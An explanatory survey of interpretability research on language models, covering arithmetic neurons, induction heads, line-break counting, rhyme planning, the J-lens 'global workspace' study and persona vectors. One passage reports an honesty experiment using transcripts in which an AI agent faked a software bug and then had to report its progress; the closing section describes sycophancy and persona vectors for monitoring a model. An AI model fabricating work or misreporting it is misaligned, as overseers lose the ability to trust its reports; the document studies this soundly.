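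Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same late neurons for arithmetic written as an equation, a word problem or a line of Python. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. The models have working neurons for these problems even when they answer wrongly, and something earlier in the model presumably fails to activate them properly. But the copied activations come from late in a run that reached the right answer, so they may largely contain the answer already, which makes the result weaker evidence of how the model calculates it.

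Feucht and colleagues found mistakes at the end of the process, when Llama turns a sum back into a month. For example, Llama gives the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. The researchers took the internal result from month questions that Llama got wrong and patched it into an addition problem. In 63% of attempts, Llama then gave the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. The neurons had added correctly in those cases.

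## How do one-word choices add up to fluent text?

Each of these circuits accounts for the choice of a single token. An answer has hundreds of tokens, which the model chooses one at a time without revising earlier ones. Yet verbs agree with distant subjects, a character keeps her name for pages, and the second line of a couplet ends in a rhyme. Part of this coherence comes from the model's access to everything it has already written. Some of it seems to require the model to work out later words in advance. Readers can rarely tell from the finished text which of these processes produced it.

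### What the loop supplies

Suppose a model has written "The lighthouse keeper was called" and gives the name "Marta" a probability of 4% (the numbers here are invented). The software draws a token at random and picks "Marta". The name is now part of the input, and the next time the keeper is named, the model may give "Marta" 95%. The name stays the same throughout the story, although nothing in the network had determined it before the draw.

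The model can also reuse its earlier computation. For each token, the software keeps two intermediate results from every attention head, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much attention later positions give that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Heads compute keys and values from the residual vector, so they can carry conclusions as well as words. If neurons at "Dallas" have already added the information that the text is about Texas, a head at a later position can retrieve "Texas" directly.

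A result computed in block 20 at one position reaches later positions only from block 21 onwards, whereas a written token enters at the first block, so the whole network can process it. Saved keys and values also never change. If the story reveals on page three that the keeper is a ghost, the model has to combine the old information from page one with the new at later positions.

### Copying from earlier text

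The best-understood way a model uses earlier text is copying. In the Aunt Sally example, the attribution graph did not explain what attention did, but two attention heads in different blocks are enough to predict "Sally" after "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt".

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token before and copies information about it. The vector at "Sally" then contains the information that the previous token was "Aunt".

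The second, in a later block, is an induction head. At the second "Aunt", it searches for a token that followed an earlier "Aunt" and finds "Sally". The head turns match scores into attention weights the same way the model turns logits into probabilities. If "Sally" scores 6 and the other four positions score 1 each, "Sally" gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4e), or about 97% of the attention. The head then copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Sally". This process doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on random strings.

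Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in very small models in 2021, and in 2022 they followed larger models through training. Early in training, the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, at about the time induction heads formed. In small models without MLP layers, removing these heads took away much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided.

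Later work gave induction heads a narrower role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry information about what task a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving opposites. On 19 tasks that a model had to learn from a few examples in its prompt, disabling function-vector heads hurt performance more than disabling induction heads. But in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing as the text got longer. It eventually exceeded the damage from disabling function-vector heads, which largely levelled off after the early tokens.

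Simple matching also fails when a text mentions both Aunt Sally and Aunt May, because "Aunt" then has two possible continuations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies other heads that collect information about the surrounding context. Induction heads seem to need this information in such cases. Disabling these other heads made models much worse at learning structured sequences, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less harm.

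### Where to break a line

Copying retrieves something already in the text, but other kinds of consistency depend on quantities that aren't written there. For example, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that continues one has to start each new line at the right place. The model receives only token numbers, which don't include letter counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

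In the main example, each line can hold 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, counting its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and Claude starts a new line.

To do this, Claude first has to count the characters in the line so far. Five attention heads in the first block each make a rough estimate. A head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly a token count multiplied by the average token length of four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's estimate is informative over a different part of the line. Added together, the estimates give a fairly good count, which heads in the second block refine.

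Claude represents the count as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, almost entirely within six dimensions. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions, and placing the counts along a single straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts.

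The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which Claude represents on a similar curve. In a simplified version with two dimensions, both lie on a circle, at two degrees per character. A width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a count of 42 is at 84. Suppose an attention head turns every count forward by 16 degrees before comparing it with the width. The count of 42 then lands on the width of 50, and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. At a count of 10, it would be 0.44. The head therefore responds most strongly when eight characters remain, whatever the line width. If count and width were single numbers, their product would keep growing along the line, with no peak near the end.

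Claude uses several such heads, each with a different offset. One gives nearly the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17, but the others respond differently to the two, so the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes them.

Finally, Claude compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents the two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates most cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

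Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the count, Claude got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. Replacing the count with a different one changed where Claude broke the line. In a common format for changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark positions, and some of the counting heads attend to them. When the researchers put "@@" in the middle of ordinary prose, these heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and Claude often failed to start a new line.

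This behaviour depends on how features and heads combine, so a list of what each part responds to would not have explained it. A feature that is active from 35 to 55 characters can't distinguish 42 from 48, and no single head produces the full curve. The account is still incomplete because Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines differ, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are likely. Models may also represent other quantities differently. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar found similar curves in three open models for quantities that depend only on the tokens themselves, but not for those that require combining information from several positions.

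### One word ahead

Claude must compute "aluminum" as the next word before it can detect that the word won't fit on the line, so line breaking involves a small amount of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) propose a strict definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model plans a word if its internal representation of that word causes it to write the word later, and also to write something beforehand that prepares for the word. Predicting a later word from the model's activations is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could probably predict several later numbers from its activations, but the model only needs to add two each time.

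The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally ends with "an accountant", but a model can choose "an" over "a" only if it already has some information about the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on such sentences. The two smallest always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and its features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold made "an" more likely in cases the models had got wrong. This held even in mid-sized models that often failed, so those models seem to have an early form of the mechanism.

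A feature for "accountant" might make "an" more likely simply because the two words often occur together. To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features while holding all the others fixed, and the effect became much weaker. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

### Rhymes

A rhyme requires the model to prepare further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues first used the carrot rhyme from the test of prose descriptions to study this in 2025, with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They found features for a planned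 word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method didn't detect some plans.

A 2026 experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the J-lens instead. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the "fight" direction in Claude's activations for the "light" direction and left the rest unchanged. The ending became "morning light". Claude writes "morning" before the rhyme, so the change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the representation of the last word had influenced an earlier one.

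This is good evidence that Claude can prepare an ending, but it comes from only one couplet. The method also makes the exchange at every token position, so it doesn't show where in Claude the plan is stored. A rhyming couplet is also an unusually favourable case, because the first line limits the last word of the second line to a small set before Claude starts writing it.

### Planning ahead or looking back

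A model could also rhyme without storing a plan at the line break, by attending back to the first line when it needs the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested which of these two methods open models use. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one line into the other, either at the last word or at the line break. They then counted how often the model's second line switched to the other rhyme.

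| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the fourteen models tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of information at the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could also read the rhyme there, but changing it had almost no effect. These models used the information at the rhyme word instead. So being able to read a future word from a model's activations is poor evidence of planning. The test used only five pairs of lines, but the difference is too large for the small sample to explain.

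In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads are mostly responsible for moving the rhyme to the line break, and patching the MLP layers there had no effect. Neurons seem to matter later. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found two heads in the smaller Gemma 2 9B that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. MLP layers then turn the information from these heads into particular words. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", the model's second line ended in "every trick". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "rain", it favoured "sun and rain".

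The studies disagree on whether models choose the earlier words of a line to suit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models by removing the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in that word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have led towards it. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen3 models and found little sign of this. When they steered a model towards a new rhyme, the line it wrote was no better at leading to that rhyme than the original line had been.

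The difference may come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and kept steering the model while it chose the ending, so the first line and the steering could both affect the rhyme, whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which let them detect a weaker influence. Both results are compatible with models that prepare a little, often just before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

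### Prose, code and long answers

There is less evidence of planning in ordinary text, which doesn't have to rhyme. Ma and Rui tried to predict upcoming words in such text from a model's activations. Their accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from how common each word is. In couplets, they could predict the rhyming word much better, although it was also about eight tokens away on average.

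Paragraph breaks may be an exception. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at a paragraph break contain about as much information about the coming paragraph as its next five to ten tokens. This needn't conflict with the negative result, since a model can represent the subject of a paragraph without representing its eighth word. But the study found only weak evidence of planning beyond the next paragraph, and it did not test whether the model uses the information in these activations.

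*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a causal example for code. A model was writing a program to form the largest number from some digits, and a feature for "sort" was active just before it wrote "digits.sort()". Suppressing this feature made the model begin a different program that didn't sort the digits. The feature influenced the choice of method, but only a couple of tokens in advance.

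How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different tasks and measured how strongly a model's processing of the prompt was related to its later choices. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the relationship had dropped to about a fifth of its initial strength by the tenth token. When the models had to find a route between two points, it stayed strong. On short routes it was stronger for the second stop than for the first, which may mean the models were working backwards from the destination. These are correlations in small models, but they suggest that training on next-word prediction doesn't by itself prevent planning.

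Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining might still discourage planning. In pretraining, the model always continues from the correct text, even after a bad prediction. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the model never has to deal with its own mistake. Post-training may reward planning more, because it often scores whole replies. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in post-trained models, though only for rhymes and short answers.

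Researchers know almost nothing about how a model organises an answer of several hundred words. The model may write an outline first, which then guides the rest because it is part of the input, but how the model produced the outline would still need explaining. The circuits traced so far explain single tokens, and the planning experiments mostly cover one line or a few words. Even a perfect circuit for every token in a letter of condolence might not explain why the letter begins with sympathy and leaves the practical matters until the end.

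## How can one network handle so many kinds of question?

A language model uses different groups of neurons and attention heads to name state capitals, add numbers and insert line breaks. With the same weights, it also answers questions that combine such skills in ways its training text may never have contained, so it can hardly have a separate circuit for every possible question.

Suppose a model can identify the country a text is about from 100 kinds of clue, such as a food, a river or a president, and can answer 50 kinds of question about that country. Linking every kind of clue directly to every kind of answer would take 5,000 connections. If all the clues led to the same internal representation of the country, and all the answers started from it, 150 connections would be enough.

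*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by a team at Anthropic, makes the most developed case that language models work like this. The team argues that Claude has a small set of representations that many parts of the network write to and read from. Much more processing happens automatically, without them.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a simple reason to expect such a set. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at the word "Jordan", before the text shows which will be relevant. Many later computations might use "basketball", and this is easiest if "basketball" always has the same direction in the residual stream, whichever player it came from. Nanda makes this argument in a review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form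 a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited.

### The Jacobian lens

To find these representations, the team built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is based on how the model's final vectors would change if one number in an earlier residual vector were slightly larger. Shone and Dunlap later used the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors.

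The effect of a tiny change is nearly proportional to its size, so a table of rates, called a Jacobian, can describe it. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, this table would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of a final vector changes as the j-th number of the earlier vector increases. Each pair of token positions has its own Jacobian, because a change at one token can affect the prediction there and at every later token.

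The Anthropic team computed these tables for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them, which gives a single table J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all texts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Here h is the residual vector to be read. Multiplying it by J approximates all the remaining layers in one step. The model's own final normalisation (norm) and unembedding table (W_U) then turn the result into logits, which softmax converts into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the vector tends to make the model output, now or later.

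The average is needed because the Jacobian for a single text reflects both what a vector represents and how the model happens to use it in that text. Suppose a researcher slightly strengthens a "spider" vector in three texts and measures how much the logits of four words rise (the numbers are invented).

| Subject of the text | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" | "venom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
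| Building webs | 1.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Treating bites | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In each text, some other word gains more than "spider" does. But "spider" is the only word that gains in all three, so it has the highest average. With more texts on other subjects, its lead would grow.

Two older tools also read words from internal vectors. The logit lens leaves out J and applies the unembedding directly, as if every layer represented words the way the last one does. This works well in late layers and badly in early ones. The tuned lens uses a table for each layer, but each table is trained to predict the model's final output.

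The three lenses gave different results for a question whose answer is "red" because it concerns Mars. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" going up through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" in the lower 58% of the network. The tuned lens's top word was "red" from 38% of the way up, without the intermediate step. Nanda explains that the tuned lens learns what usually follows from a vector, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation.

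The same contrast appears in an open model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website Hugging Face, applied both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher.

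### The J-space

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer. These vectors far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so any activation can be written exactly as a sum of them, and being such a sum doesn't distinguish one activation from another.

So the team defines the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points reached by adding up a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. Every activation then has a J-space part, which is the nearest such point, and a remainder. The J-space vectors lie in the same residual stream as everything else, and the same neurons write to them, so the J-space is not a separate place in the network, despite its name.

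The team measured the limit of 25 by adding J-lens vectors one at a time to a reconstruction of the activations until the next vector improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

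A test with word lists showed that 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, the J-space held nearly the whole list of 80 after Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. The J-space evidently held the category "animals", spread over many animal words. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

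The J-space has meaningful contents only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Before that range, the lens gives mostly noise, and after it, the lens shows the next token.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

To find out whether Claude uses what the lens shows, the team changed the contents of the J-space and checked how its answers changed. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The swap leaves any part of the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged.

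The simplest test concerned what Claude reports. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", and after a swap it said "Rugby". The team then tested whether changing the rest of the activation would have the same effect. Without using the J-lens, they derived a vector for each concept from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when the team scaled both changes to the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new word into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

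This result is less surprising than it looks, because the J-lens picks out directions that make a model say particular words. Questions that require a step the model doesn't write out are a harder test, because the swapped word is not the answer. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the team replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

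The team repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The swap produced the answer that matched the new middle step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point, and that the swaps did not succeed merely because the "spider" vector already contained a little of "8".

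To compare the J-space with the rest again, the team averaged activations over prompts that implied the same middle step, such as China, through different clues. About 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, against 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the concept's J-space contents at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of cases, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

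In longer calculations, several such steps appear in sequence. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the network, then 42, then 49. The same set of experiments included the soldier couplet, in which swapping a planned rhyme changed an earlier word.

### One swap, several answers

These swaps show that a model can use a middle step, but a shared set would require many different computations to use the same step. The team therefore took several prompts about France and made the same swap in each, replacing "France" with "China". Claude then named China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. The parts of the network that retrieve capitals, languages and continents apparently all use the same vector.

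The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the amount they subtracted and added. Sharing of this kind therefore occurs in some cases but far from all, at least as far as the J-lens can detect.

Swaps worked best for countries, whose vectors were strongly present before the swap, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were weak. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in a form that doesn't match the words for them. The second possibility is easy to imagine because Llama's neurons track sums using cycles, and a number's position in several cycles at once would not be a single direction to swap.

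The network's weights also seem to favour J-space contents. The team measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to vectors pointing in different directions. In the middle layers, the response to J-lens vectors was up to about ten times the response to random directions, while the output vectors of single neurons did not produce an unusually strong response. Certain attention heads also copied J-lens vectors from token to token more strongly and accurately than other vectors.

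When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that did this best, Claude's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads in the same layers caused no such fall. In ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads matter far more for moving J-space contents than for writing ordinary text.

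What enters the J-space depends on the task. In one experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, Claude correctly wrote an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Claude used the information both times, but the word "adjective" entered the J-space only when the answer required it.

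### Fluent Spanish without "Spanish"

The most informative experiments distinguish between using a fact to write and using it to reason. The team gave Claude eight short passages, each in a recognisable language that the text didn't name, and several tasks for each passage. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question's tokens.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
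|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language followed the swap on nearly every trial, while its continuations of the text and its ability to notice a foreign sentence hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often during all the tasks, so a word's presence there does not mean that the model is using it for the current task.

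A model therefore doesn't need to use the concept "Spanish" to write good Spanish. The parts of the network that produce Spanish words and endings can respond directly to the Spanish text, much as a fluent speaker conjugates a verb without thinking of the rule's name. This helps explain how a reply can be fluent but wrong, since a fault in the shared representation doesn't necessarily affect the grammar.

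However, the swap was not applied to the tokens of the passage, so attention could still fetch information about the language from them when Claude continued the text. The passage was just as available when Claude named Victor Hugo, which suggests that the two tasks use different routes. But the result cannot rule out that continuing the text depends on J-space contents at the passage's tokens.

A test with line breaks closes this gap because the team altered the vectors at every position. Claude can end a line at the right width by tracking the line's length on a curve in the residual stream. While Claude did this, number words were absent from the J-space, and a swap that would have turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

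When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Claude answered "46" before the swap and "65" after it. When asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered "F" before and "S" after. The same pattern held across eleven passages. Claude can evidently copy a count from its automatic processing into the J-space when a question requires it, and then use the count in a new way, such as spelling it.

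The team also removed most of the J-space at once. They ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, in a band of layers. They spared the vectors for words that Claude was already likely to say next, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer. Most predictions in ordinary text changed little, but the effect on fourteen tasks varied greatly.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
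|---|---|
| Little or none, even with the widest band of layers | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia, translation, summaries, writing sonnets |
| Large for direct answers, much smaller when Claude wrote out its steps | School maths problems |

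The maths result fits the theory particularly well, because a model that writes "21" can read it back as a token and doesn't have to hold it in the J-space.

The other results fit less neatly. Most of the tasks whose scores held up require the model to judge something or choose from given answers, while most of those whose scores fell require it to produce something new. That difference could explain much of the table without any distinction between automatic and flexible processing. Trivia questions usually need one step of recall, which the team elsewhere counts as automatic, yet the trivia score fell.

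The team also suggests that one could define a task as automatic for a model if the task doesn't need the J-space. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks don't need the J-space, so the evidence has to come from tasks that anyone would have classified as automatic or not in advance, such as continuing a text and naming an author. The team admits that it cannot yet predict whether the model will use the J-space for any given task.

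If the theory is right that the same representations serve both speaking and silent reasoning, then changing what a model would say if asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. To test this, the team trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty whenever someone interrupted a task with a question about its principles. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and now had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised it to 0.22. Nanda was impressed by the method but points out that other theories could have inspired it too, so its success is little evidence for this theory in particular.

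### What the lens misses

The J-lens can only list single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. The team partly solved this with a variant that has a vector for each of about 12,700 words. To make each vector, they averaged Claude's activations at the end of passages that led up to the word, then corrected for what such activations have in common. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with this variant changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the variant sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

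Even a perfect list of words would not show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about a spider's legs or from a story about eight spiders. The noise in the first third of the network is also hard to interpret. Those layers may contain nothing that could be expressed in words, or the approximation may be too crude that far from the output.

A more serious limit is that the J-lens finds variables rather than algorithms, as Nanda notes. It can show 21 and then 42 in Claude's activations without showing which neurons doubled the number. Nanda considers it well established that models store intermediate results in some shared space, but the team does not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. A shared format would explain how a single result can serve many circuits, but not how the network brings the right result and the right circuit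 together for a new question.

Nanda and two colleagues found a hint of something closer to an algorithm. Their J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B often listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" after ambiguous sentences. Qwen normally recognised the pun in one test sentence, "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it was more likely to miss the pun and praise eggs as a healthy breakfast. They call the finding preliminary, partly because strong steering can damage a model in other ways.

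### Results in other models

Nanda's group had built this lens to check the paper's claims, and the results were mixed. Swaps had a weak effect on what Qwen reported. Telling Qwen to think about something while it copied an unrelated sentence had a moderate effect on what the lens showed. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words succeeded, but those on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the experiment.

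The two-step questions are the most important case. Swapping the middle step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the final answer worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus one for "capital city". If so, a model could get "Paris" by adding the two, without first identifying France. In Claude, the middle step took effect earlier than the answer, which is evidence against this simpler account, but there is no such evidence yet for Qwen.

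The J-lens did worse still on the much older GPT-2. It ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all eleven layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. More training text did not help. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after that, although later words are part of what it is designed to capture. Weak next-token prediction alone would not mean the lens had failed, because in Claude the J-lens also predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, yet finds more of the silent steps. Nobody involved looked for silent steps in GPT-2, which may be too small to perform many. These results are a good reason not to assume that every language model has a J-space worth reading.

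In another review in the collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study possible consciousness in AI ask whether the representations in Claude belong together. Some might be easy to report because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, with little connection between the two groups. The J-lens would find both, since both make certain words more likely. Butlin and his colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but want better evidence that the set forms a unified system. The attention heads that favour J-lens vectors are evidence of unity, but their scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

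### The comparison with the brain

The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed it into a theory of the brain. The theory holds that specialised systems for vision, language or movement do most of their work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all these systems can use it.

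Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels between the human workspace and Claude's J-space. People can report the contents of their workspace, hold only a little in it at once, and need it for deliberate reasoning but not for routine tasks. The J-space resembles the human workspace in each respect. They are particularly struck that the J-space developed during training, without anyone designing it.

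An early draft of the paper lacked evidence for one sign they consider essential. In the brain, a stimulus either enters the workspace fully or fades away, even at the threshold of perception. The team then added a test that replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

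In another added test, the team gave Claude a text that hinted at France and told it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex holds back an automatic response.

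They also list large differences. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. The brain probably has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, while in Claude the same neurons carry both J-space contents and everything else. Claude also has no body, and its conversations don't change its weights.

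All of this concerns function, meaning what information a system can report and reason with. Philosophers call this access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. The Anthropic team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once science explains the functions in enough detail. Butlin and co-authors consider the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has found in language models. They remain highly uncertain about experience, partly because it may require a living body or some other condition that Claude doesn't meet.

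Claude's descriptions of its own experience don't settle the matter. When the team ablated part of the J-space, Claude's accounts of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, though still coherent. Its descriptions of how a person feels while waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way.

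## Why do the answers sound like a person?

Ablating part of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of both itself and a person flatter. This would make sense if a model learns to describe itself and people from human writing, and uses the same mechanisms for both.

Replies seem lifelike partly because the model was pretrained on text written by people. To predict that text well, it has to predict apologies, jokes and worries. Post-training then favours one of the many characters the model could write, a helpful assistant that says "I". Readers also contribute, because people are quick to see a mind in fluent text.

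People can get the impression of a mind from a simple program. The classic example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It used simple rules, many of which turned a user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. ELIZA had learned nothing from human writing and had no representation of anyone's feelings. The impression of a mind is therefore weak evidence of what a program contains, and researchers have to look inside a language model for the effects of pretraining and post-training.

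### Directions for character traits

One way to look is with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, explains the method. It starts from a description of a trait in words, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An automated procedure collects activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

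v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

steered activation = h + α × v

As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose activations average (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for frank ones. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). With α at 0.5, adding α times the vector changes an activation of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4), which should make the reply more flattering. A negative α should make it franker. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model, for example to check whether further training has unintentionally changed its character.

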